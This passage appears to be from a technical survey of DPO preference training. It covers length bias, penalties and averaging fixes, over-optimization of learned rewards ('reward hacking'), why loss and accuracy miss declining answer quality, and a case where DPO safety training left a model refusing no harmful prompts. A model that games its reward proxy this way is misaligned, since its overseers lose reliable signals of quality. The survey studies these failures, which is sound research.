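When DPO moves probability away from the training answers, some of it can go to much longer answers. Reinforcement learning had already made models wordier, and researchers usually blamed reward models that overrated long answers. DPO has no separate reward model, but its preference data may also favor longer answers. Its implicit reward is also a sum over tokens, so it depends on the answer's length.

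### From a slight preference to a strong habit

Park, Ermon and colleagues (2024), in *Disentangling Length from Quality in Direct Preference Optimization*, were the first to study the problem in DPO. They trained Pythia 2.8B on Anthropic's dialogue data and on Reddit summaries. In the dialogue data, preferred answers averaged 79.6 tokens and rejected answers 75.7. In the summaries, the averages were 37.9 and 35.2. These 5% and 8% differences are small compared with how much lengths vary within each dataset, but the trained models' answers were on average about twice as long as those in the data. Lower values of $\beta$ produced longer answers.

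A bias can grow greatly even when training fits the judges' preferences exactly. The optimal policy contains the factor $e^{r/\beta}$, so a low $\beta$ turns a small difference in reward into a large change in behavior. Suppose the reference model is equally likely to give a short or a long version of an answer, and judges favor the long version 55% of the time. The correct reward difference between the two versions is then 0.2.

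| $\beta$ | Odds of the long version multiply by | Share of long versions |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1.5 | 60% |
| 0.1 | 7.4 | 88% |
| 0.05 | 55 | 98% |

None of these margins is inflated. The objective rewards the model for giving the slightly better answer nearly every time, and a low $\beta$ means only a small penalty for departing from the reference model to do so. This could account for much of the doubling in length that Park and colleagues saw. But the expected increase is hard to calculate, because average lengths don't show how often judges favor the longer of two otherwise equal answers.

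Ferrara, Rumi and Bonchi (2026), in *BA-DPO*, found that DPO strongly amplified a feature unrelated to length. They added a signature to the end of each answer in UltraFeedback and simulated sixty annotators who, on average, favored women's names by about 1.0 in log-odds, a 73% preference. DPO raised the share of women's names in a small Qwen model's signatures from half to 96%. Inflated margins may have contributed, but the formula predicts a shift in this direction.

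### What adding up tokens does

Suppose training has raised the log-probability of each token by 0.02 on average, compared with the reference model. With $\beta$ at 0.1, the implicit reward of a 150-token answer is $0.1 \times 150 \times 0.02 = 0.3$, and that of a 300-token answer is 0.6, twice as large only because the answer is longer. The figure of 0.02 is realistic, since Ferrara and colleagues measured average log-ratios of 0.033 and 0.018 per token for two DPO-trained models on their own outputs.

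If the average log-ratio is −0.02 instead, the rewards are −0.3 and −0.6, and the longer answer scores worse. In practice, the average is positive on text the trained model writes and negative on text typical of the reference model. DPO trains on fixed answers whose probability often falls, so the sum may well penalize longer answers during training. Summation alone therefore can't explain why outputs get longer.

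*Eliminating Biased Length Reliance of Direct Preference Optimization via Down-Sampled KL Divergence* (Lu, Li and colleagues, 2024) argues that DPO overestimates the reward of a long preferred answer, which then contributes more to the updates. A longer answer does add more token terms to the gradient, but an overestimated reward also widens the margin, which reduces the pair's weight. With β = 0.1, a pair with a 300-token preferred answer and a 150-token rejected one has a margin of 0.3 and a weight of 0.43 if every token has a log-ratio of 0.02. If every log-ratio is −0.02, the margin is −0.3 and the weight is 0.57. Summing log-ratios over tokens therefore gives pairs with longer preferred answers more weight when the log-ratios are negative, which is the opposite of what the argument suggests.

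Another argument comes from Liu, Bai and colleagues (2024), in *Length Desensitization in Direct Preference Optimization*. They differentiate the loss with respect to the probabilities of the two answers and find

$$\left|\frac{\partial \mathcal{L}}{\partial \pi_\theta(y_w \mid x)}\right| \Big/ \left|\frac{\partial \mathcal{L}}{\partial \pi_\theta(y_l \mid x)}\right| = \frac{\pi_\theta(y_l \mid x)}{\pi_\theta(y_w \mid x)}$$

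DPO gives equal weight to the log-probability gradients of the preferred and rejected answers, whatever their lengths. Some researchers conclude instead that it pushes hardest on whichever answer is longer, because the derivative of the loss with respect to an answer's probability has that probability in its denominator, and longer answers have lower probabilities. The derivative is correct, but training changes the model's parameters, not the probabilities directly. The chain rule multiplies each derivative by $\pi_\theta \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta$, which cancels the denominator, leaving equal weights. If the ratio of these derivatives did govern the updates, a 300-token preferred answer with token probabilities of 30% would outweigh a similar 150-token rejected answer by a factor of about $10^{78}$.

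The number of token terms still matters. A model ends an answer by writing a special end token, and a long answer has many positions where the text continued instead. Raising the probability of a long preferred answer makes continuing more likely at each of these positions, while lowering the probability of a long rejected answer makes it less likely. These effects should roughly cancel if long answers are preferred and rejected equally often, but if they are preferred more often, the model should learn to write more. Summing the token terms therefore more plausibly amplifies a length bias in the data than lengthens answers by itself.

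Lu and colleagues tested how much the number of tokens matters with two sets of 27,000 pairs from UltraFeedback. The preferred answer was always longer in one set and always shorter in the other. A 13-billion-parameter model averaged 49.7% on five benchmarks before DPO, 51.0% after training on the first set and 40.6% after training on the second. When they trained on the second set with SamPO, their variant of DPO, which randomly samples the same number of tokens from both answers before adding up the log-ratios, the average recovered to 49.7%. The way DPO counts tokens can thus seriously reduce accuracy when preferred answers are shorter, although this comparison did not measure output length.

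### Regressions of reward on length

Park and colleagues tested whether the implicit reward favors length by regressing it on the number of tokens. Length explained little or none of the variation among answers from the preference data, but 30% to 46% of the variation among answers that the trained models wrote. They conclude that the reward has almost no length bias on answers like those in the data but develops a strong one when the models extrapolate beyond it. *Optimal Transport-Based Token Weighting scheme for Enhanced Preference Optimization* (2025) reports a similar lack of length bias on test pairs, where DPO's reward differences stayed near 0.1 regardless of the difference in length.

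The contrast could partly arise without any learned preference for length. On text that a model writes itself, the expected log-ratio at each token is a KL divergence, which is never negative, so reward tends to accumulate as the answer gets longer. On answers from a dataset, the expected log-ratio can be negative. The implicit reward is also calculated from the trained model's own probabilities, so it is nearly circular to say that a model writes long answers because its implicit reward favors them.

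*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* extends the regression to models with 1 billion, 2.8 billion and 6.9 billion parameters:

$$\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)} = \gamma\,|y| + \epsilon$$

Here $|y|$ is the length of the model's answer to a held-out prompt, $\gamma$ is the fitted slope and $\epsilon$ is the part that length doesn't explain. Length explained much more of the variation in the smallest model than in the other two. It also explained more when a tight KL budget kept the model close to the reference. The proposed explanation is that a model that has limited capacity, or that must stay close to the reference, relies on the simplest feature that separates good answers from bad ones.

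Accumulation may explain part of the result for model size, because the smallest model moved furthest from the reference under the same settings, but it doesn't explain the result for KL budgets. If each token's probability changes less, the accumulated reward should be smaller relative to random variation, and length should explain less of it, not more. This makes it more likely that length is one of the first things models learn from preference data.

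### Penalizing length in the loss

Park and colleagues derived a version of DPO that discourages length, often called R-DPO. They subtract a penalty of $\alpha$ per token from the reward in the original objective:

$$\max_\pi\; \mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}\big[r(x,y) - \alpha|y|\big] - \beta\,\mathrm{KL}\big[\pi(\cdot \mid x)\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(\cdot \mid x)\big]$$

The steps that led to DPO now give an optimal policy proportional to $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}\,e^{(r-\alpha|y|)/\beta}$. Solving for the reward gives

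$$r(x,y) = \beta\log\frac{\pi^*(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)} + \alpha|y| + \beta\log Z(x)$$

The last term cancels between the two answers as before. The difference in length does not, and the loss for a pair with margin $m$ becomes

$$-\log\sigma\big(m + \alpha(|y_w| - |y_l|)\big)$$

The penalty has a plus sign because it treats length as a partial explanation of the label, which leaves less for the policy to learn. With $\alpha$ at 0.01, a preferred answer that is 100 tokens longer than its rival adds 1 to the value inside $\sigma$, which lowers the pair's initial weight from 0.5 to 0.27. If the preferred answer is 100 tokens shorter, the weight rises to 0.73. The penalty doesn't prevent inflation, because the best margin for a pair with one label is still infinite.

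On both datasets, the penalty kept answers much closer in length to those of the fine-tuned model. Penalized runs with a low $\beta$ produced answers as long as those from ordinary runs with $\beta = 0.5$, but their win rates, as judged by GPT-4, were close to 20% higher on dialogue and 15% higher on summaries.

Experiments with the penalty also suggest why DPO often reaches its best score early. In an ordinary run on the dialogue data, answers were almost twice as long as the fine-tuned model's within the first tenth of an epoch, and the win rate peaked there. Length and KL divergence kept rising afterwards. GPT-4 tends to favor longer answers, so Park and colleagues suggest that the model quickly raised its win rate by writing longer answers and then failed to learn subtler features. With the penalty, the win rate improved throughout two epochs and ended higher, with answers almost half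 as long. In *Scaling Laws*, however, penalized models still over-optimized, possibly more severely than unpenalized ones.

The right penalty size is hard to choose. Ferrara and colleagues trained two models on MultiPref, a dataset of judgments from 227 real annotators, and compared how well the implicit reward predicted labels for pairs with very different lengths and pairs with similar lengths. It was more accurate on the pairs with different lengths after DPO, but less accurate on them after R-DPO with $\alpha$ at 0.005, which they interpret as a reversed bias toward short answers. With $\alpha$ at 0.02, a value from earlier work, the smaller model's answers shrank to 138 tokens, and 70% of them used Markdown formatting, up from 62% after DPO.

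In reinforcement learning too, a length penalty can cause other problems. *Reward Bias Substitution* (Lamparth, Fein and colleagues, 2026) subtracted one from the reward used to train a three-billion-parameter Llama model. The penalty shortened answers from 204 tokens to 170, but accuracy on open-ended trivia questions fell from 56% to 41% and the model expressed more confidence. Training without the penalty changed neither accuracy nor confidence. Shorter answers are therefore weak evidence that a correction has improved the model.

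### Averaging or discounting tokens

Meng, Xia and Chen (2024), in *SimPO*, replace the sum with an average and drop the reference model:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{SimPO}} = -\log\sigma\left(\frac{\beta}{|y_w|}\log\pi_\theta(y_w \mid x) - \frac{\beta}{|y_l|}\log\pi_\theta(y_l \mid x) - \gamma\right)$$

Here $\gamma$ is a target for the difference between the two rewards, not the slope of the earlier regression. Two answers with the same average log-probability per token get the same reward, regardless of length.

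In the SimPO paper, Mistral-7B produced long, repetitive text when it was trained without averaging the log-probability over tokens. Its length-adjusted win rate on AlpacaEval 2 fell from 21.5% to 11.9%. On held-out answers, the rank correlation between length and average log-probability was 0.34 for SimPO with averaging, 0.82 without it, and 0.59 for DPO.

The result from SimPO without averaging overstates the effect of summation in DPO, because that version also has no reference model. If every token has a probability of 30%, a 300-token preferred answer starts about 181 units of log-probability behind a 150-token rejected one, and training has to raise the probability of long text to close the gap. In DPO, every pair starts with a margin of zero, so there is no such gap to close. Meng and colleagues also note that DPO's outputs were about as long as SimPO's or slightly shorter, despite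 the higher correlation.

SimPO can also make answers far too short. When Lu and colleagues trained Pythia 2.8B on Anthropic's dialogue data, answers averaged 15 tokens with SimPO and 250 with DPO. One SimPO answer was just "Sure!" where the preferred answer offered to send links. GPT-4, the judge, still preferred SimPO's answers to the fine-tuned model's in 79% of comparisons, compared with 74% for DPO's, so it doesn't always favor longer answers.

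Liu and colleagues keep the sum but discount the part of the longer answer that has no counterpart in the shorter one. If the shorter answer has $n$ tokens, their method, LD-DPO, replaces each answer's log-probability with

$$\sum_{t \le n}\log \pi(y_t \mid x, y_{<t}) + \lambda\sum_{t>n}\log\pi(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})$$

where $\lambda$ lies between 0 and 1. Setting it to 1 gives ordinary DPO, and setting it to 0 ignores the extra text. Suppose $\lambda$ is 0.5 and applies to both the trained and the reference model. In the earlier example, the 300-token answer then earns 0.45 instead of 0.6, compared with 0.3 for the 150-token answer.

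The table shows average lengths in tokens and length-adjusted win rates on AlpacaEval 2.

| Model | Length: start, DPO, LD-DPO | Win rate: start, DPO, LD-DPO |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-13B-Chat | 452, 487, 449 | 23.5%, 25.5%, 28.2% |
| Llama-3-8B-Instruct | 326, 393, 308 | 38.3%, 40.2%, 44.0% |
| Qwen2-7B-Instruct | 373, 437, 356 | 34.1%, 35.6%, 40.9% |

LD-DPO removed all of the added length and improved quality more than DPO did. But Liu and colleagues tuned $\lambda$ for each model while using fixed settings for R-DPO and SimPO, so LD-DPO's lead over those two methods may be partly due to tuning.

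The best $\lambda$ was 0.3 for the Llama-2 model, 0.5 for Llama-3 and 0.6 for Qwen2. Ignoring the extra text completely never worked best, presumably because some of it contained real improvements. The paper suggests that stronger models need less discounting because they learn more from the content. This fits the finding that length explained more of the reward in the smallest Pythia model.

### How much depends on the data

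Experiments on Llama-3-8B-Instruct show that DPO doesn't always lengthen answers. The win rates below are adjusted for length, but the experiments used different judges, so only the change within each row is meaningful.

| Experiment | Source of the answers in each pair | Change in length after DPO | Win rate before and after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Meng and colleagues | The model itself | −3% | 26.0%, 40.3% |
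| Liu and colleagues | Other models (UltraFeedback) | +21% | 38.3%, 40.2% |
| Lu and colleagues | Other models (UltraFeedback) | 0% | 22.9%, 23.2% |

The loss has the same form in all three, so summation alone can't explain the different changes in length. The first row also shows that DPO can greatly improve length-adjusted scores without adding any text. *Token-weighted Direct Preference Optimization with Attention* (2026) found that DPO raised win rates on Arena-Hard, a benchmark of difficult requests, while shortening answers by 8% for an instruction-tuned model and by 27% for one with only supervised fine-tuning.

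Changing the preference labels can shorten answers without changing the loss function. *Bias Fitting to Mitigate Length Bias of Reward Model in RLHF* (2025) corrects the length bias of the reward model that chooses the preferred answers. With the corrected model, average answer length fell from 638 to 543 characters, and the length-adjusted win rate rose from 69.3% to 72.6%. The correction also shortened answers when SimPO replaced DPO, although SimPO already averages its reward over tokens.

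Labels don't always favor length. *One Bias After Another* (2026) found that several recent reward models penalize long answers, apparently because their developers had curated the training data to remove the opposite bias. These models sometimes preferred a short wrong answer to a long correct one. Developers can also shorten answers on purpose. *Between Underthinking and Overthinking* (2025) used SimPO to shorten mathematical reasoning.

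Label bias doesn't fully explain the longer answers, however. MultiPref's annotators favored answers at least 1.5 times as long as their rivals by 0.99 in log-odds, and answers with Markdown formatting by 0.98. DPO lengthened answers by 96 tokens in a 0.5-billion-parameter Qwen model and by 68 in an 8-billion-parameter Llama model. But after adjustment for length, it increased Markdown use by no more than the random variation between runs.

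Summation may not explain the difference, because SamPO, which counts equal numbers of tokens from both answers, produced even longer answers than DPO in both models. In Lu and colleagues' own experiments, SamPO shortened answers on dialogue but lengthened summaries. Length may be easier to amplify than Markdown because a model can extend an answer at almost any point, whereas Markdown depends on a few specific choices.

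### Symptom of inflation or separate bias

Inflation can make length bias worse. In the example where judges favor the long version 55% of the time, a margin of 0.5 instead of 0.2 would raise the share of long versions from 88% to 99% at a $\beta$ of 0.1. Answers also tend to get longer with more training. Lu and colleagues saw answers grow longer over three epochs of DPO, and running DPO repeatedly with an updated reference model lengthened them further. *Debiasing Online Preference Learning via Preference Feature Preservation* (2025) reports that length penalties reduced length only a little in this repeated training.

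Most of the evidence nevertheless points to a separate bias. In Park and colleagues' experiment, the model's answers had nearly doubled in length within a tenth of an epoch, long before the repeated passes that produced the extreme margins in Sasaki and Sato's run. Length also changed independently of how far the model moved from the reference. Ferrara and colleagues' BA-DPO adds a learned parameter to the loss to represent how much annotators favor long answers, so that the policy doesn't have to fit that preference. It removed about half of the length that DPO added, with almost no change in KL divergence per token. R-DPO removed 77% to 89% of the added length, with slightly higher KL divergence than DPO.

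A length bias in the labels and a low $\beta$ are thus enough to make answers longer, though inflation may add to the effect during long training. Margins can also inflate even when both answers have the same length. Training on pairs matched for length would test this account. If it is right, answers should stop getting longer while margins still inflate.

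## Whether a growing margin means better answers

In Park and colleagues' run on dialogue data, the model's win rate peaked within the first tenth of an epoch, while its KL divergence from the reference model kept rising. This pattern suggests over-optimization, in which a model keeps improving on its training objective while the quality of its answers stalls or falls. Researchers first measured the effect carefully in reinforcement learning, where the objective is the score from an explicit reward model. DPO has no such score, so it is less obvious what a DPO model over-optimizes.

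### Over-optimizing an explicit reward model

Collecting human judgments at hundreds of points in training would cost too much. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) therefore replaced people with a "gold" reward model with 6 billion parameters and treated its scores as the truth. The gold model labeled 100,000 pairs of answers. The researchers used these labels to train smaller "proxy" reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters. They then optimized language models against a proxy and tracked both the proxy and gold scores.

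They optimized in two ways: by reinforcement learning, and by best-of-$n$ sampling, which draws $n$ answers and keeps the one with the highest proxy score. Under both methods the gold score first rose and later fell, even as the proxy score continued to climb. With $d$ as the square root of the KL divergence from the initial model, the gold score followed

$$R_{\mathrm{RL}}(d) = d\,(a - b\log d), \qquad R_{\mathrm{bon}}(d) = d\,(a - b\,d)$$

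where $a$ and $b$ are constants that differ between the methods and depend on the proxy's size and training data.

The first formula peaks at $d = e^{a/b-1}$, where its slope, $a - b - b\log d$, is zero. For example, if $a$ is 2 and $b$ is 1, the gain over the initial model is 2.0 at a KL divergence of 1, peaks at 2.7 at a divergence of 7.4, returns to about 2.0 at 25, and falls to zero at 55. Two models can therefore be equally good even though one has moved much further from the initial model, and only the nearer one would benefit from more training.

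Gao and colleagues attribute the decline mainly to text unlike anything in the proxy's training data, where the proxy score no longer tracks the true score. Random errors in the proxy don't easily explain the decline. If the proxy score were the true score plus independent, normally distributed noise, selecting for high proxy scores would partly select for noise, so the true score would rise more slowly than the proxy score, but it would still rise.

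Larger proxies and more data both helped. Proxies trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons barely beat chance. Using four times as many comparisons improved the gold score substantially, but training four times on the same comparisons did not improve it. A KL penalty had much the same effect as stopping early and didn't raise the gold score at any given KL divergence.

### What a DPO model over-optimizes

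In DPO, the language model and the reward are the same object. Rearranging the definition of the implicit reward gives

$$\pi_\theta(y \mid x) = \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)\,e^{\hat r(x,y)/\beta}$$

This is the formula for the optimal policy, with $Z(x)$ equal to one, so every model is already the exact optimum for its own implicit reward, however bad that reward is. Reinforcement learning can fit a reward first and exploit its errors later. In DPO both happen at once, because overrating a strange answer means making it more probable.

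*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* acknowledges that "reward hacking" is not well defined for DPO. It looks instead for the same pattern, in which answers improve and then get worse as the model moves away from the reference model.

Searching for answers to which a DPO model assigns especially high probability comes closer to the classic case. Rafailov and colleagues did this with beam search, which extends several partial answers in parallel and keeps the most probable ones. With a 2.8-billion-parameter Pythia model, keeping five partial answers raised win rates by 10 to 15% compared with keeping one. Keeping more than five lowered win rates again and made the answers extremely long. By their analysis, this is equivalent to searching for high learned reward with a penalty for moving away from the reference model, so the decline resembles what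 Gao and colleagues saw with a faulty proxy.

### Sixty-three training runs

The main experiments in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* used Pythia models with 1 billion, 2.8 billion and 6.9 billion parameters. After supervised fine-tuning, each model trained for one epoch on 92,000 pairs of Reddit summaries, with three losses and seven values of $\beta$. GPT-4 compared the resulting summaries with those in the dataset for 256 held-out prompts.

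For a pair with margin $m$, the three losses are

$$\text{DPO: } -\log\sigma(m), \qquad \text{SLiC: } \max(0,\,1-m), \qquad \text{IPO: } (m-1)^2$$

DPO always favors a larger margin. SLiC stops pushing once the margin reaches 1, and IPO pushes it back down if it goes higher.

Under all three losses, win rates rose and then fell as KL divergence increased. With 256 prompts, a win rate near 50% has a standard error of about 3 percentage points, so a small dip in one run means little, but the pattern recurred across many runs. Where a low $\beta$ allowed the model to move far from the reference, the win rate peaked after about a quarter of the epoch, or 23,000 pairs, then declined while KL divergence kept rising. No pair had yet appeared twice, so repeated training on the same labels cannot have caused the decline.

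DPO and SLiC performed similarly, while IPO over-optimized less and generally ended at a lower KL divergence for the same $\beta$. SLiC over-optimized even though its loss puts no pressure on a pair whose margin is above 1, so over-optimization doesn't seem to require unlimited pressure on the margin. Reaching a margin of 1 can still involve a lot of movement, since at a $\beta$ of 0.01 the log-probability gap between the answers has to widen by 100 units.

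Model size made a large difference. The 1-billion-parameter model moved furthest from the reference model, had low win rates and showed signs of over-optimization almost immediately. The 6.9-billion-parameter model was less prone to over-optimization and showed little or none when trained with IPO.

Other experiments found the same rise and fall. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* repeated the test with Google's Gemma 2 2B on Anthropic's dialogue data, using DPO and SLiC. In *Understanding the performance gap between online and offline alignment algorithms*, Tang, Guo and colleagues (2024) trained 770-million-parameter models with IPO on four datasets and treated the judgments of an 11-billion-parameter preference model as the truth. They also ran an online version, in which the model wrote new answers throughout training and a separately trained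 preference model labeled them. The online version over-optimized too, but it generally produced better answers at the same KL divergence and reached a higher peak, so the damage at a given divergence depends on how the model was trained.

The timing of the peak varies. In *Provably avoiding over-optimization in Direct Preference Optimization without knowing the data distribution* (2026), DPO's win rate on AlpacaEval 2 rose for the first few epochs before dropping significantly. Stopping those runs after a quarter of an epoch would have missed the peak.

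### How well the old law fits

Gao and colleagues' formula for reinforcement learning, $R(d) = d(a - b\log d)$, where $d$ is the square root of the KL divergence, also fits the Pythia results when GPT-4 win rates replace gold scores. Its typical error was half that of a quadratic function of the KL divergence.

But a quadratic in $d$, the square root of the divergence, fitted about as well. Apart from a constant, that is the formula for best-of-$n$ sampling. The data support a rise and fall with $d$ but cannot distinguish between the two formulas, and a shared curve doesn't show that DPO and reinforcement learning fail for the same reason. Gao and colleagues also tested their best-of-$n$ formula on new data, choosing it using values of $n$ up to 1,000 and then correctly predicting the results up to 60,000, whereas the DPO curves were fitted to runs that had already finished.

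### Why loss and accuracy miss the decline

Developers commonly monitor implicit-reward accuracy, the share of pairs in which the preferred answer has the higher implicit reward. In the Pythia experiments, this accuracy had little or no correlation with win rate for DPO and SLiC. IPO showed a weak positive correlation, but only because larger models scored higher on both measures. Among models of the same size, there was no discernible relationship. The loss was no better than accuracy at predicting win rate.

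These measurements came from held-out prompts. In ordinary supervised learning, a developer can detect overfitting by checking when held-out loss starts to rise. That check would not have found the best DPO checkpoint here.

Tang and colleagues found an even sharper contrast between how well models rank answers and how well they write them. Their online models wrote better answers than their offline models, but ranked slightly under 50% of the pairs in the preference dataset correctly, which is about chance, while the offline models ranked 60% to 70% correctly. Among the offline runs alone, ranking accuracy had little correlation with win rate.

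*Preference learning made easy* (2025) gives a simple reason: the answers in a fixed dataset may be very unlikely under the trained model. If a model would write each of two answers once in a trillion attempts, ranking them correctly adds to its accuracy but has no effect on what users see. The loss has the same weakness because it depends on the same pairs, and the null space described earlier allows probability to move to other text without changing the loss.

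An appendix to *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* suggests a further mechanism at the level of tokens. In reinforcement-learning terms, the value of a partial answer depends on the values $Q_i$ of all the tokens that could come next, through

$$V = \beta\log\sum_i e^{Q_i/\beta}$$

At a low $\beta$, $V$ is close to the largest $Q_i$. If nine possible tokens have a value of 0 and training mistakenly gives a tenth token a value of 1, $V$ rises by 0.16 when $\beta$ is 1 and by 0.77 when $\beta$ is 0.1. An error about a token that appears in no training answer can thus make the text before it look better. This would help explain why runs with a low $\beta$ deteriorate early, but it remains a hypothesis.

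Accuracy is more useful near the start of training. *Preference Learning Algorithms Do Not Learn Preference Rankings* (2024) reports a strong correlation between ranking accuracy and win rate while a model is close to its reference. Ranking accuracy in that paper is how often the model gives the preferred answer the higher probability, without subtracting the reference model's log-probabilities. Even so, the finding suggests why accuracy can seem reliable in a short run but fail to reveal the decline in a longer one.

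In *Understanding Likelihood Over-optimisation in Direct Alignment Algorithms*, Shi, Land and colleagues (2024) studied the gap between preferred and rejected answers. They trained two of Cohere's Command R models, with 7 billion and 35 billion parameters, using DPO, IPO and a hinge loss like SLiC's. They measured the average log-probability per token of both kinds of answer, and used a reward model to compare the trained models' outputs with those of other systems.

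The settings that produced the widest gaps did not produce the best answers. For DPO and IPO with the smaller model, very wide gaps coincided with falling win probabilities after about 1,000 updates, roughly halfway through the data. The best models usually fell in the middle of the range for the probability of both preferred and rejected answers. The gap in this experiment differs slightly from the margin, because it averages over tokens and leaves out the reference model, but DPO does widen it.

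### When a falling likelihood accompanies improvement

A model's answers can improve even as the preferred answers become less probable. In the Pythia experiments, win rates first rose and then fell as the probability of held-out preferred answers declined. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* concludes that falling likelihoods are not necessarily a problem and are even necessary for improvement in this setup. They are necessary because a model cannot improve without moving away from the reference, which lowers the likelihoods by the KL identity, but harmful movement lowers them too.

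Tang and colleagues' runs support the weaker claim that the two can occur together. Preferred answers lost probability in every run, including the online runs that produced the best answers, though the decline was clearest in the offline runs. Shi and colleagues likewise found that win probability was highest at intermediate likelihoods. A curve with one bend fitted their results with about a quarter less error than a straight line.

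A modest fall in the probability of preferred answers (displacement) may help by making outputs more varied. That would suit open-ended requests, but on two sets of trivia questions, which test factual recall, models that gave preferred answers a higher probability also scored higher. The best amount of displacement may therefore depend on the task, which a single win rate would not show.

### A nearly perfect run that changed nothing

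A small case from October 2026 shows that metrics can also look good when the model's answers have not changed. *Manacá-1B-Instruct-2* (Menezes, Cardoso and Porto, 2026) describes attempts to make a Brazilian Portuguese model with 1.7 billion parameters refuse harmful requests. In one attempt, on the first generation of the model, each pair had a good refusal as the preferred answer and the model's own harmful answer as the rejected one. The table shows two rounds of DPO with $\beta$ at 0.1.

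| Updates | Preferred reward | Margin | Training accuracy | Refusals on held-out prompts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 24 | about 0 | 0.006 | 56% | not reported |
| 153 | +0.85 | 1.03 | about 100% | 0 of 16 |

After the second round, the model ranked nearly every pair correctly, and the preferred refusals had become more probable, so likelihood displacement was not the problem. Yet the model's behavior did not change, even on training prompts. With only 16 held-out prompts, the result is compatible with a true refusal rate of up to about 19%, but even that is far below what a developer might expect from the training accuracy.

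Menezes and colleagues point out that the metrics score each token of two fixed answers given the tokens before it. When the model writes its own answer, it has to produce the first token of a refusal itself. Training could make the rest of a refusal much more likely once one has begun, while the model still almost never begins one.

The refusal could also have remained very unlikely despite its reward. At a $\beta$ of 0.1, a reward of 0.85 means the refusal became about 4,900 times as probable. A refusal that started at one in a billion would still have a probability of only about one in 200,000. The margin of 1.03 was not inflated either, since it implies a preference probability of 74%. Accuracy reaches 100% once every margin is above zero, however small.

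Two other DPO attempts failed. Supervised fine-tuning on a mix of refusals and ordinary helpful answers worked, and the final second-generation model gave safe answers to 97% of 218 held-out prompts. Supervised fine-tuning directly raises the probability of every token in a refusal, including the first.

### How much divergence the data can support

Gao and colleagues found that more comparisons led to better results, but no simple law for the effect. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, derived one in September 2026. In their model, each possible answer has a true reward drawn from a normal distribution with standard deviation $\sigma_r$, and a fraction $p$ of all answers is relevant to any given prompt. With $M$ comparisons and a KL divergence of at most $K$, the average gain over the reference model cannot exceed

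$$\sigma_r\sqrt{2\min\{K,\;\log(1+2pM)\}}$$

The two terms are separate limits. A policy that stays within a divergence of $K$ can raise the average of a normally distributed reward by at most $\sigma_r\sqrt{2K}$. The other limit comes from the data, because $M$ comparisons involve at most $2M$ different answers and nothing is known about the rest. Even the best of $n$ random answers exceeds the average reward by only about $\sigma_r\sqrt{2\log n}$.

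The useful divergence therefore grows with the logarithm of the number of comparisons. In the most favorable case, where $p$ is 1, it is 7.6 for a thousand comparisons and 14.5 for a million. This thousandfold increase in data less than doubles the useful divergence and raises the maximum gain by 38%.

Aouad and colleagues used a 70-billion-parameter gold model to test how the best gold score changes with the number of comparisons, $M$, which they varied from 600 to 300,000. The score grew roughly linearly with $\sqrt{\log M}$, and this fit explained 95% to 99% of the variation across their settings. For the smallest proxy model, $\log M$ fitted about equally well.

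These tests used explicit reward models to select or reweight sampled answers. They did not train a policy, so the numbers above are not settings for DPO. Gao and colleagues found that reinforcement learning uses far more KL divergence than best-of-$n$ to achieve the same gain, and DPO may differ from both. The bound also marks only the point where improvement must stop. Beyond it, a larger budget would not make an ideal learner better or worse, so a decline requires errors in the learned reward.

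For DPO, the result suggests using a higher $\beta$ or stopping earlier when the dataset is small. The loss does not adjust for dataset size, because with one label per pair, an infinite margin minimizes it however many pairs there are.

### Reading the training curves

A margin that stays near zero shows that training has barely begun to separate the preferred and rejected answers, as in the first Manacá round. A large margin shows only that the model separates them. Developers who know how often judges agree can also check for inflation by comparing held-out margins with that rate, but this doesn't show whether the model's own answers have become worse.

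The preferred answer's reward is hard to interpret without knowing how training began, and no known threshold separates a useful fall in it from a harmful one. Dividing the reward by $\beta$ gives the change in log-probability, which makes runs with different settings easier to compare. Shi and colleagues propose the entropy of the ten most likely next tokens as an additional signal. It measures how evenly probability is spread among those tokens. With DPO and IPO, this entropy rose and then fell, and its peak often coincided with the peak in win probability.

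Low accuracy can show that the model has failed to learn from the pairs, and a large gap between training and held-out accuracy suggests memorization. But accuracy should not be the basis for choosing which checkpoint to keep.

KL divergence is the best guide to how far a run has gone when comparing runs of the same model and method. It cannot locate the peak in answer quality by itself, because at the same divergence, answers may be improving in one run and getting worse in another. But estimating $\mathrm{KL}[\pi_\theta\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}]$ already requires sampling answers from the model in training, so a developer can give those same answers to a judge at each checkpoint and stop when the win rate no longer improves.

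## How implicit rewards behave on unfamiliar text

DPO trains a model that writes answers and an implicit reward that scores them. On unfamiliar text, either can fail while the other works. Tang and colleagues' online models, for example, wrote good answers but ranked answers poorly. Everyone who uses the model depends on how it behaves on unfamiliar prompts, but the reward's accuracy in ranking unfamiliar answers matters mainly to developers who use it to label new data.

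### A first comparison with explicit rewards

In *On the Limited Generalization Capability of the Implicit Reward Model*, Lin, Seto and colleagues (2024) trained explicit and implicit rewards on the same preference data and compared how often each ranked the preferred answer higher. They trained Gemma-2B, Gemma-7B and Mistral-7B, each on one of three datasets. They tested the rewards on held-out pairs from that dataset and on pairs from five others, which covered dialogue, web-based question answering and summaries.

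On held-out pairs from the training dataset, the explicit and implicit rewards were about equally accurate, with the explicit reward ahead in 52% of experiments. On the other datasets, the explicit reward was ahead in more than 90%. The implicit reward was modestly less accurate, by 3% on average and 7% at worst. It also did worse when only the prompts were new (news articles after training on Reddit posts) and when only the answers were new (Llama-3-8B's answers to familiar kinds of prompt).

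A small loss of accuracy can still matter if the reward is used to label more training data. Lin and colleagues ran DPO on Gemma-2B, which raised its length-adjusted win rate against GPT-4 from 5.9% to 10.1%. They then ran two more rounds in which the model wrote new answers and they used a reward to choose the preferred ones. The win rate reached 13.9% with the explicit reward and 11.1% with the implicit one.

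### Why the exact words matter

An explicit reward model condenses the prompt and the whole answer into one vector $h_{x,y}$ and takes its inner product with a trained vector $u$:

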